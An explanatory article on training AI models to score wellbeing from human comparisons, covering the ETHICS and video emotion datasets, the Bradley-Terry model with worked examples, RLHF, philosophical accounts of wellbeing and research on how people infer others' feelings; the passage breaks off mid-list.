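# Learning Preferences from Human Judgements about Wellbeing, and Whose Judgements Should Count

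## What does it mean to learn preferences from judgements about wellbeing?

Learning preferences from judgements about wellbeing means training a machine-learning model on people's opinions about how good situations are for someone. Raters compare situations, and the model learns to give higher scores to the ones they judge better. Developers can then use the scores to steer an AI system. The method raises the question of whose judgement should count when people disagree about how well someone's life is going. Health economists and moral philosophers were debating this question long before the method existed.

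In a typical task, a rater reads two short scenarios and says which is more pleasant for the person in them. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which someone with an interfering mother goes on a first date. In one scenario the mother insists on text messages during the date, and in the other she insists on coming along. The one with text messages is ranked as more pleasant. The pair comes from ETHICS, the paper's dataset for testing language models' knowledge of ordinary moral judgements, which has about 23,000 such pairs. Crowdworkers wrote sets of scenarios and ranked the scenarios in each set. Seven other workers then re-ranked each set, and the researchers kept it only if a majority agreed with every comparison between neighbours in the ranking. A model learned a utility function from the remaining sets. This function gives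 each scenario one number, which should be higher for the more pleasant scenario in a pair.

### Rater, subject and target

The rater supplies the judgement and is, in this case, a paid worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The subject is the person whose feelings or wellbeing the rater judges, here the one on the date. The target is what the model's score should match. Hendrycks and colleagues had workers rank "from the usual perspective of a typical person from the US", so their target was a shared view of how such a person would feel.

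The subject's own report could not have been the target, because the scenario is only a sentence or two of text and nobody went on the date it describes. A rater can therefore disagree with the other raters, but no fact about the subject can prove the rater wrong. The scenarios are also in the first person ("I went on my first date"), which probably makes it easy for raters to slip from judging for the typical American to judging for themselves.

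*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) instead made the rater and the subject the same person. For its Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE) dataset, workers watched short silent videos and reported which of 27 emotions captured how each one made them feel. The dataset contains 61,046 videos, and the target for each is the distribution of answers from 12 to 15 workers. A worker can say with authority that a clip of someone falling over amused them, but that answer gives a model very little information about the person who fell.

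### Five questions for a rater

Even with the roles settled, a rater may face quite different questions. Suppose Daniel has entered a mountain race he has wanted to finish for years. On a wet Saturday, he can go for a three-hour run or stay on the sofa with a film. The rater is his friend Ruth, who knows him well.

| Question | Ruth's answer | Her reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How would you feel? | Better on the run | She loves running in the rain |
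| How would a typical person feel? | Better on the sofa | Most people hate three hours of cold and wet |
| How would Daniel feel? | Better on the run | He gets restless and gloomy indoors |
| Who is better off, the Daniel who runs or the Daniel who rests? | The one who rests | His knee is still healing, and a long run could cost him the race |
| Which would you choose for him? | The run | He has made up his mind, and she thinks the decision is his |

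Ruth's answer flips at every line because each line asks a different question about the same two Saturdays, so she has not contradicted herself. She can answer the question about Daniel because she knows him. A crowdworker who has only two sentences about a stranger mostly has to rely on how most people would feel, so a dataset may contain opinions about a typical person even when its questions are about a particular one.

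In practice, instructions to raters can mix different questions. For a second dataset, Video to Valence (V2V), Mazeika and colleagues showed workers pairs of videos and asked which one other workers would find more pleasant. Workers who were unsure were to say which they themselves found more pleasant. The instructions also suggested imagining that they were standing next to the person with the camera, and let workers skip a pair if they could not tell which video people would prefer to watch. If a clip shows a cyclist crashing into a hedge, other workers may find it funny, while a bystander may be horrified. The researchers wanted to measure viewers' wellbeing, so ignoring the cyclist's is consistent with their aim, but the advice to imagine being there shifts raters' attention from a viewer's reaction to a bystander's.

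V2V gives some indication of how much the mixing matters in practice, because all its videos also appear in VCE. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether workers' reports of their own emotions predict the pleasantness rankings. A simple statistical model that used all 27 emotions got 89.6% of the comparisons right, while one that used only joy got 51%, about the same as guessing. So for these pairs, the pooled answers to "how do you feel?" largely predict the answers to "what would others find pleasant?". The 89.6% figure overstates the overlap in general, because the researchers kept a pair only when at least eight of nine workers agreed on it, and they chose many of the pairs because the emotion labels were far apart. A pair like Daniel's two Saturdays, where the two questions have different answers, would probably have split the workers and been dropped from the data.

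### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is morally admirable or beautiful. The standard classification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows, has three families of theory. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants, and objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person for reasons beyond pleasure and desire. Philosophers usually distinguish these theories with Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), which gives you whatever experiences you would most enjoy, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of your life, without your ever noticing that you are plugged in. A simple hedonist has to call that an excellent life, but a desire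 theorist can answer that you wanted to write the novel and didn't actually write it.

Philosophers have not settled on any of the three theories. Hedonists reply that the intuition against the experience machine may be unreliable, and the encyclopedia entry warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at the thought experiment. Desire theorists have to answer Derek Parfit's example of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for more every morning. Someone with a free supply would satisfy a great many desires with no obvious gain in wellbeing. Objective list theorists are accused of élitism because they seem to say that things can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them.

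Asking about feelings, whether Ruth's, a typical person's or Daniel's, assumes the hedonist account of wellbeing, or at least that pleasure tracks the other goods well enough to stand in for them. Hendrycks and colleagues justify asking about feelings by the strong influence of pleasure and pain on wellbeing, and Mazeika and colleagues call pleasure "the least contentious intrinsic good". These are good reasons to measure pleasantness, but they give less support for measuring it alone. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow that wellbeing may have several components.

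"Who is better off?" doesn't specify an account of wellbeing, so raters have to supply their own, and two raters may use different ones without anybody noticing. This question also lets raters consider objective goods such as friendship most directly. "Which would you choose for him?" elicits what Ruth wants for Daniel, while the desire theory is concerned with what Daniel wants. The question fits that theory only if Ruth chooses as Daniel would, or if the rater and the subject are the same person.

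### Where wellbeing judgements enter the training of AI systems

Chatbots are the best-known products of learning from comparisons. Their developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose main stages Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe. In four steps it goes like this:

1. A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
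2. Raters say which answer is better, usually under written instructions.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on the pooled comparisons, so that it can score any piece of text. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one answer wins depends on the difference between two scores.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, adjusts the language model until its answers score highly.

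Wellbeing judgements enter most easily when raters compare answers. A developer could ask them directly which answer leaves the user better off. Less direct versions are already in use. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 8*, from his course on the subject, that OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained on such comparisons, told raters how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness and harmlessness are largely about effects on people, so raters who apply them are already making rough judgements about someone's wellbeing. If the instructions leave "better" vague, raters have to decide what it means. Lambert lists as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

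Whether raters judge for themselves or for someone else also depends on who does the comparing. When ChatGPT shows a user two answers side by side, the user knows why they asked the question and will be affected by the answer. A contractor comparing answers to a stranger's question has to guess what that person needs. The training data records both comparisons as one answer being preferred to another.

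The other way to use wellbeing judgements is to train a separate wellbeing model and use its score as part of the reward, or as a check on the reward. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that models with this kind of knowledge might steer a chatbot's text or help an AI agent choose good actions over bad ones. Mazeika and colleagues cite later work that used wellbeing scores to steer agents in text environments.

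Either way, a powerful optimiser then tries to raise the score. Lambert and colleagues prefer to describe a reward model as an optimisation target rather than an accurate picture of human values, and they note that training often pushes a language model further than its reward model can usefully guide it. If the raters answered a slightly different question from the one the developer had in mind, more training will not correct the mismatch.

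### Preference, judgement and choice

In RLHF, the term "human preferences" covers several things that philosophers distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a comparison made by an agent, as when Ruth prefers one thing to another. The claim that one thing is simply better than another is not in itself anybody's preference. A judgement, here, is a claim about how things are, such as "Daniel would be better off resting", and it can be mistaken. A choice is the act of picking one of the available options.

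Economists have good historical reasons for conflating these. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so from the late nineteenth century they increasingly based their theories on preferences instead. "Utility", which had meant a quantity of pleasure, came to mean a number that represents a preference ranking. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to go further and define preference by choice, with no reference to mental states, though most economists did not follow him. The utility function in ETHICS has the mathematical form of the newer notion, but it represents pleasantness, as the older one did.

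Choices are an unreliable guide to wellbeing. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which often rely on watch time, even though videos that provoke envy or anger can hold people's attention and leave them worse off. The philosopher Hausman criticises defining welfare by preferences, and also defining preferences by choices or self-interest. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, suggests that the word "preference" has two senses, one closely tied to choice and the other to welfare. If he is right, a dataset of "preferences" needs to be labelled with the sense its raters had in mind.

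RLHF was developed around cases that have no right answer. For example, *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, compares two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. But there is a fact about Daniel's mood on Saturday evening. Ruth may get it wrong, and her answer is useful as evidence about his mood. Providing evidence is only one of the roles that a rater's answer can play.

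Her answer also doesn't have to match what she wants. Suppose Sam has entered the same race and badly wants to beat Daniel. Sam can correctly judge that Daniel would be better off on the sofa and still hope that he goes running. A stranger can make the same judgement without caring which he does. If the ETHICS workers followed their instructions, they set their own tastes aside and reported what a typical American would find pleasant, which is closer to a prediction than to a preference of their own. Conversely, Ruth would choose the run for Daniel while believing that it is worse for him.

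Stephen Darwall links judgements about wellbeing to preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wellbeing, he suggests that for something to contribute to a person's wellbeing is for it to be something one ought to want for her sake, insofar as one cares for her. On this view, a judgement about someone's good leads to a preference only for a rater who cares about that person, and even then it settles what the rater ought to want, which may differ from what the rater does want. Sam does not care about the person he is judging. A worker who earns 35 cents a task, as those of Mazeika and colleagues did, may or may not care, and the label does not show which.

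A developer who trained on Sam's judgements would get a score that goes up when Daniel rests his knee, while training on Sam's preferences would give one that goes up when Daniel wrecks it. Both datasets would list the winner and loser of each comparison, and the same formula fits either.

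## How is a wellbeing score fitted to people's comparisons?

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score, U, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a rater puts A above B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic sigmoid, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 5 gives it more than 99%.

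Nobody knows the scores at the start, so a training procedure has to work them out from the raters' answers. For each answer it calculates a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log σ(U(s1) − U(s2))

s1 is the scenario the rater preferred, s2 is the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual answer. An answer with a predicted probability of 99% adds 0.01 to the loss, one with 50% adds 0.69, and one with 1% adds 4.6. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

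If there are only a few options, each can have its own score, which training adjusts directly. For thousands of written scenarios or videos, a neural network calculates each score from the content, and training adjusts the network's weights instead. Changing the weights to fit one comparison also changes the scores of situations that no rater has seen. This lets the model make predictions about new situations, but it also causes some of its stranger scores.

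### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 raters compare three ways to spend a Sunday afternoon: lunch with an old friend (A), gardening (B) and clearing out a cupboard (C). Of these raters, 80 put A above B and 70 put B above C. For the first pair, each of the 80 adds −log σ(gap) to the loss and each of the other 20 adds −log σ(−gap), where the gap is U(A) − U(B). Three possible gaps give these totals:

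| Gap between A and B | Predicted share for A | Total loss over 100 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 69.3 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 50.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 64.9 |

With a gap of 3, the 20 votes for B alone add 61 to the loss. The loss is lowest when p, the predicted share of votes for A, equals the actual share. Widening the gap slightly lowers the loss from each vote for A at a rate of 1 − p and raises the loss from each vote for B at a rate of p. These effects balance when 80 × (1 − p) = 20 × p, so p = 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. The same calculation for B and C gives a gap of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

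None of the raters compared A with C, but the scores lie on a single line, so the two gaps add up to about 2.2. Since σ(2.2) is 0.90, the model predicts that 90% of raters would put lunch above the cupboard.

Real raters' judgements could contradict this. Majorities can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of scores can reproduce all three results. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes a model that allows for such cycles by taking both options at once and predicting the winner without scoring either. Such a model needs a lot of data to learn the consistency that a utility function has built in. It also doesn't give a developer a single number to increase, which reinforcement learning needs.

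The Bradley-Terry formula is often explained with a random utility model, in which a person compares two utilities after a random error is added to each, and so sometimes picks the worse option. As Benavoli and Azzimonti explain, errors with a Gumbel distribution lead to the logistic formula above, while errors with a normal distribution lead to the model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The choice of distribution makes little difference here, since Thurstone's model predicts 91% for lunch over the cupboard. It matters more that the explanation describes one uncertain person, because disagreement between people can produce the same scores. If eighty raters are sure of A and twenty are equally sure of B, the gap is 1.39, the same as we would expect from a hundred raters who each have an 80% chance of choosing A.

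### What a gap measures

The scale has no natural zero. If you add 10 to every score, the gaps between scores stay the same, and so do the predictions and the loss. The sign of a score therefore doesn't show whether a situation is good or bad for someone.

The gaps are measured in units of agreement between raters. Almost everyone would rather have $101 than $100. If 99 of 100 raters say so, the gap is log(99) = 4.6, more than three times the gap between lunch and gardening, even though an extra dollar does almost nothing for anyone's life. If all 100 say so, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights. Conversely, suppose half the raters think that moving abroad for a dream job would be far better for someone than staying with a partner, and half think it would be far worse. The gap is then 0, even though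 every rater thinks a great deal is at stake.

If every judgement were equally noisy, the gap between two scores would reflect the size of the difference in wellbeing, because people should agree more often when the difference is larger. But the noise varies between pairs, since comparing two careers takes much more guesswork than comparing two sums of money.

This matters when someone does arithmetic with the scores. A developer who adds scores up across people, or weighs a 10% chance of one outcome against the certainty of another, is treating the gaps between them as amounts of wellbeing. Health researchers who fit disability weights (numbers for how bad a health condition is) to comparisons have the same problem, and need a different kind of question to anchor their scale. Scores from two separately trained models can't be compared directly either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always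 Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compares reward models only on measures that rescaling doesn't change, such as how often each model picks the right option.

### Fitting scores to written scenarios

Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models with this loss on about 13,700 of the pleasantness pairs in ETHICS. They asked people for rankings instead of ratings partly because a coarse number scale would not separate scenarios that are almost equally good. Some sets of scenarios share a first sentence, so a model has to rank them by the details that differ. In one pair, a person learns of their cancer on their birthday in one scenario and on their wedding day in the other.

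The rest of the pairs form two tests. To find hard pairs, the researchers repeatedly trained two small language models on four-fifths of the candidates and tested them on the remaining fifth. The pairs with the highest losses became the hard test. They drew the normal test from the other pairs, after another round of checking for agreement. Most people should agree even on the hard pairs, because the researchers had already discarded the sets on which their workers disagreed.

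| Model | Normal test | Hard test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Average of word vectors | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-3 (examples in the prompt only) | 73.7% | 64.8% |
| BERT-large | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% |

The model in the second row ignores word order, so word choice alone must be enough to get a fair number of pairs right on the normal test. It does worse than guessing on the hard test, probably because the selection favoured pairs in which the obvious cues are misleading. The two small models used for the selection were related to BERT and RoBERTa, which makes the hard test especially hard for models of that family. GPT-3 rated each scenario from 1 to 10 without further training, and its score may have dropped less partly because it made different mistakes from the two small models.

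Hendrycks and colleagues also looked at individual scores from RoBERTa-large. "My cup is half full" scored 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" scored −1.7. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2, winning $101,000 scored 14.9 and winning $101,101 scored only 11.5. Under the formula, the 3.7-point gap between the first and last prizes means the model predicts that 98% of raters would prefer $100,000 to $101,101. A utility function with an accuracy of nearly 80% can therefore still fail on an obvious comparison, and an AI system that searched for high scores could well choose outcomes that the function had wrongly scored in this way.

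The money scores are wrong on any account of wellbeing. Whether some of the other odd scores are wrong depends on what they are meant to measure. Saving 1,000 lives scored 8.8 and saving 1,000,000 scored 9.3, which is far too small a gap if the scores measure how much good was done. But the workers had ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them, and somebody who saves a million people probably doesn't feel a thousand times better than somebody who saves a thousand, so the scores may be about right as predictions of the rescuer's mood. Similarly, the researchers count the different scores for a half-full and a half-empty cup as an error because the amount of water is the same, but people who call the cup half empty may well be in a worse mood. The model's scores for seeing one starving child (−10.9) and seeing lots of starving people (−7.8) are harder to defend, because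 they rate the second as less unpleasant.

The problem probably comes partly from which scenarios were compared. In the worked example, gardening links lunch to the cupboard. In ETHICS, workers only compared scenarios within the same set, so no chain of comparisons connects a set about lottery wins with a set about car accidents. You could add 10 to every score in just one set without changing the training loss. The network puts all the sets on one scale by generalising from the wording, without any comparisons between sets to correct it. In one of the reported examples, "Everyone on Earth died" scored higher than "I got into a severe car accident".

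Training on comparisons seems to suit pleasantness. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from the AI company Anthropic, compares it with imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce good examples. Training on comparisons did significantly better on the pleasantness pairs, while the two methods did about equally well on the yes-or-no questions in the other parts of ETHICS. A likely explanation is that pleasantness comes in degrees, which yes-or-no labels don't record.

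### Fitting scores to videos

VCE, unlike the other video dataset from 2022, does not need the Bradley-Terry model. Workers reported the emotions they felt and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 10, and Mazeika and colleagues trained models to predict each clip's distribution of emotions directly. They counted a prediction as correct if the model's top emotion was among the viewers' top three. The best model was correct for 68.9% of the test clips. Always answering "amusement" would be correct for 35.7%, so a good part of the score reflects how many of the clips are funny.

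Mazeika and colleagues trained a video model to produce scores from the comparisons in V2V, using the same loss as ETHICS. They first collected six answers for each pair, stopped if those already showed a lot of disagreement, and otherwise collected three more. For pairs that passed the eight-out-of-nine filter, they recorded only the winner. In the worked example, the gap of 1.39 came from the 20 dissenters, but V2V doesn't record dissent, so every pair counts as unanimous. In both V2V and ETHICS, the order of the scores therefore reflects raters' judgements, but their spacing depends more on the network and how long it trained.

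The best model put 86.7% of the test pairs in the right order. For lists of three or four videos, it got the whole order right only 44.6% of the time, against 17% for guessing. A single mistake makes the whole order wrong, but this explains only part of the drop. A list of four has three pairs of neighbouring videos. If the model got each pair wrong 13.3% of the time, at most 40% of these lists would contain a mistake, and it would get at least 60% right. The comparisons inside the lists must therefore be harder than average, perhaps because the videos are closer together in pleasantness. An AI system that has to pick the best of several options has a task more like ordering these lists than ordering pairs.

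Most of the model's ability came from learning to recognise actions. Without earlier training on Kinetics, a large collection of videos labelled with what people are doing, its accuracy on pairs was only 63.4%. Extra training on the emotion data from VCE made almost no difference.

The emotion data is informative, though, when it comes directly from viewers. The simple statistical model that predicted 89.6% of the V2V comparisons from reported emotions is a small utility function. It gives each emotion a weight, adds up the weighted reports for each video and compares the totals. The video model came within three percentage points of that accuracy using only the video, so on pairs as clear-cut as these, viewers' reports add little to what a model can work out from the video.

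### A direction for pleasantness

A model may need very few labels to do this kind of task. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether such embeddings already contain something like a wellbeing score. Their method has three steps:

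1. They turned every ETHICS scenario in the training set into an embedding. One of their embedding models was OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which produces 1,536 numbers for each text.
2. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction along which the embeddings differ most. Each scenario's position along this direction is a single number. This step uses no labels.
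3. They fitted a logistic regression to the difference between the two positions in each pair. The labels decide only which end of the direction is the pleasant one and where to draw the line between the two answers.

The result is essentially a Bradley-Terry model in which a scenario's score is its position on a line that the researchers found without consulting any raters. It got 73.9% of the normal test pairs right, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large trained on all the labelled pairs.

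There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The workers who wrote the scenarios were asked for sets that vary in pleasantness, so it isn't surprising that pleasantness varies most. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dataset is a form of supervision. In a collection of recipes, the main direction might run from sweet to savoury. The averaged word vectors, a rather crude method that ignores word order, reached 67.9% on the same test, only six percentage points below the single direction. The 73.9% is also an unusually high result among many combinations of embedding model and prompt.

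Using 300 directions instead of one raised accuracy to 81.8%, about the same as ALBERT-xxlarge's. This version depends more on the labels, because the regression has to learn a weight for each direction. With a single direction, bigger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones in the same family, but this never happened with 300.

If a language model has already learned from ordinary text which situations people describe as pleasant, the raters' comparisons mostly help the training procedure find that information in the model. The resulting score then depends partly on the people who wrote the text, though nobody chose them as raters.

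Researchers have since looked for similar directions inside language models. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) builds one from short first-person passages about emotional states, with 56 passages for each state. In one passage, the narrator has soup on the stove and nowhere to be before dark. Each state is labelled, for example, as "positive". This method doesn't require raters to compare anything, but someone still has to decide which states count as pleasant.

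### Results with newer models

Most of the accuracies so far come from models now several generations old. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, report that GPT-4 already did much better, with 88% on the hard test against 67% for ALBERT-xxlarge. They used only 100 pairs, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. They also showed GPT-4 both scenarios together and had it pick the one that a normal American would prefer, while ALBERT-xxlarge had to score each scenario without seeing the other. Choosing directly is probably easier, but it doesn't produce a utility function. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), by contrast, GPT-4 scored 1.1 percentage points below RoBERTa-large on the pleasantness pairs, even with examples in the prompt.

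*JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) is a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS with nearly 20,000 pairs of this kind. One pair contrasts two effects of dry air: a futon that dries faster and a thirsty throat. GPT-4o got 93.4% of a sample of 1,000 pairs right after seeing eight examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini got only 59.7%, but it scored above 90% on the commonsense morality questions in the same dataset, so poor Japanese can't be the reason. As in ETHICS, the pairs tested had passed a filter, and the people who checked the labels had agreed only slightly more often than chance. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and later models may well do better, though there isn't much room for improvement on uncontroversial pairs.

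The reward models used in RLHF may not learn to judge wellbeing as a by-product of their training. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models and related systems and studied five well-regarded reward models in detail. They first gave each model a fixed question, with one of the two scenarios as the answer. The five models scored the more pleasant scenario higher between 42% and 56% of the time, about as often as guessing would. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation instead, accuracy on the normal test rose to between 69% and 79%. The largest of the five went from 41.7% to 69.3%. It also had the highest score on RewardBench, the standard test for reward models.

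So these models have some information about pleasantness, but it affects their scores mainly when the prompt makes pleasantness the criterion. This is reasonable for a model meant to judge answers, since the best response to a request for a sad story is not a cheerful one. But a developer can't assume that a general reward model also works as a wellbeing score. Even with the better prompt, all five did worse than ALBERT-xxlarge did in 2020, though ALBERT-xxlarge had trained on thousands of pairs from the same task.

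The wording of the question is easy to get wrong in other ways. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses the ETHICS training pairs to find out which parts of a language model are involved in moral reasoning. It prompts the model to say which situation is "more pleasant from a utilitarian perspective". But the workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant each was for one person, whereas a utilitarian adds up the wellbeing of everyone affected.

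The evidence on emotions is more mixed. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) reports close agreement between language models and people. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) tests models that handle images and video as well as text. On a range of harder tasks in it, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores from 11 to 65 out of 100. Because that model is small and the tasks use different measures, the range is better evidence of how uneven the ability is than of how well the best systems perform.

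*StimuVAR* (2024) presents a model that predicts viewers' emotions on VCE and also explains its predictions. One of the paper's measures is how often the prediction and the reasoning are both right. The reasoning is hard to judge, though, because VCE records what viewers felt but not why.

### Predicting people's own reports

In the tasks with written scenarios, the right answer is whatever most raters said. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) instead used each person's own answer as the target. The study used data on 64,000 people in 64 countries from the World Values Survey, which asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a ten-point scale. Four language models predicted each person's answer from details such as income, health, education and country.

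The four models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary linear regression. The weakest model's shortfall of about 0.4 points is considerable, roughly the size of the effect of losing a job or getting married. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other answers to the same survey, and the four models were fairly small even at the time. Still, the regression is about as simple as a statistical model gets, and it used no information about human life beyond the survey.

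All four models underestimated how much income and a feeling of freedom matter, and overestimated the damage done by unemployment and poor health. Three of the four also greatly overestimated how much education matters once income and similar factors are taken into account. After the same kind of adjustment, countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above, but the models mostly predicted differences of no more than half a point. They underestimated how satisfied people are in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and overestimated it in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. The models were generally less accurate in poorer countries with less internet access.

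Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on how people talk about wellbeing. For example, people often describe education as a mark of success, so a model may link it to satisfaction regardless of what surveys show. To test this, the researchers gave the models made-up findings about absurd factors, such as having a dinosaur companion or listening to unicorn voices, with one linked to higher satisfaction and the other to lower. They then asked about phrases that lay between the two in meaning. Three models' predictions changed smoothly as the phrases moved from one meaning to the other, and the researchers conclude that the models treat similarly worded factors as having similar effects. This is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem, because a person who knew nothing else about dinosaur companions might reasonably guess in the same way.

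Giving the models findings from underrepresented countries improved their predictions a lot, but a gap remained. The largest errors were for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, so a system that used these predictions to decide who needs help would be least accurate for the people in greatest need.

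## How accurately do people judge how others feel and fare?

Raters, like language models, misjudge how satisfied people are with their lives, and a model that learns from raters' answers will learn any mistake that most of them share. How often raters are wrong depends on the evidence they have, which is usually a person's expression, choices and circumstances.

### Working backwards from a smile

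Psychologists often describe such judgements as Bayesian inference. The judge starts with a probability for each possible explanation, then updates it according to how well the explanation predicts the evidence.

Suppose Ruth hands Daniel a cup of tea without asking whether he wants one, and he smiles. Beforehand, she thought it equally likely that he did and didn't want tea. She thinks he would smile 80% of the time if he wanted it and 40% of the time if he didn't, because he is polite. Bayes's rule then gives:

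P(wanted tea | smile) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

If Daniel smiled at everything, she would learn nothing from the smile. Her estimate also depends on how often he wants tea: if she knew it was only one time in five, the probability after a smile would be 0.33. If he also finishes the cup, which he does 90% of the time with tea he wanted and 30% of the time with tea he didn't, her original estimate rises from 0.67 to 0.86, assuming the two clues are independent. If he smiles and finishes the cup out of the same politeness, the empty cup adds less.

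*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) sorts the related inferences people make about emotions into types. For example, Ruth might predict how Daniel will feel if he misses the race, or see him come home beaming and guess what has happened.

Choices can be read in the same way. In an example from Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Alice picks a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If it was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. If it was also the only box with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie. The model in the paper assumes that people choose an option with a probability that depends on its utility:

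P(choosing option j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_n))

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting a reward model means inferring scores from choices, and Jern and colleagues propose that people do something similar when they watch each other choose.

They tested this by giving each of 85 students cards showing 47 choices by hypothetical people. About half the students saw choices between bags of sweets, and the rest saw choices between sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet, X, or a tolerance for one particular shock. Someone who takes X when they could have had A, B, C or D instead probably likes X, but someone who takes a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with only one sweet may just want more sweets.

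The model's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. A cruder version, which considered only how likely each choice would be if X were the person's favourite, had a correlation of −0.51 for sweets. It failed mainly because it ignored other explanations for a choice, such as when a person is offered a single bag and will take it whatever they like best.

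This way of thinking starts early. According to *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, children recognise by about 18 months that other people can have different preferences from their own. By preschool age, they can use statistical evidence to infer those preferences. For example, someone picking only red sweets from a mostly green jar is stronger evidence that they prefer red than if the jar were mostly red. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, found that a simple economic model of choice predicts children's inferences in several such experiments.

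### Predicting emotions on a game show

Emotions are harder to model because they depend on what a person hoped for and expected. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) studied predictions about players of "Split or Steal", the final game of a British television show. Two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

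The researchers' model first uses a player's choice to infer their expectations and their motives, which include money, fairness and reputation. It then compares the result with what the player wanted, what they expected and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it converts these comparisons into predictions for 20 emotions, using weights learned from 554 people's predictions.

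A further 1,512 people predicted the emotions of 20 players, each shown with a photo and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". Agreement between the model's predictions and theirs was 0.854, where 1 means identical predictions. It fell to 0.762 when the model did not infer players' motives from their choices, and to 0.663 when it represented players as caring only about money. People expected about as much joy from a player who split and took half the pot as from one who stole and took all of it, so they weren't treating money as a measure of happiness.

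But these numbers don't measure whether people predict emotions correctly, because the researchers made up the outcomes and there were no real reactions to compare the predictions with. Some predictions look like stereotypes. When a player split and was betrayed, people expected more envy from the software engineer than from a city councilman. A model that reproduces people's predictions will reproduce this one. Ogg and colleagues found that language models agree closely with human ratings of emotional material, but those ratings could also be wrong.

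Houlihan and colleagues cite one result that does use people's own reports. A simple classifier used human ratings of 25 features of an event, such as who caused it and how likely it was, which are the kind of features psychologists think determine emotions. Across 6,000 real events, it picked the emotion the person had reported from 14 options 51% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the features are informative, but knowing a lot about how an event affects someone still leaves much room for error about what they felt.

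### Why behaviour alone cannot fix preferences

Ruth could learn from the smile only because she already had figures of 80% and 40%. If she swapped them, the smile would count against the tea, and the answer would be 0.33. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that she couldn't learn the right figures by watching Daniel, however long she watched.

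They describe a person with three components:

- The reward function, R, says how much the person wants each outcome.
- The planner, p, turns wants into actions, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.
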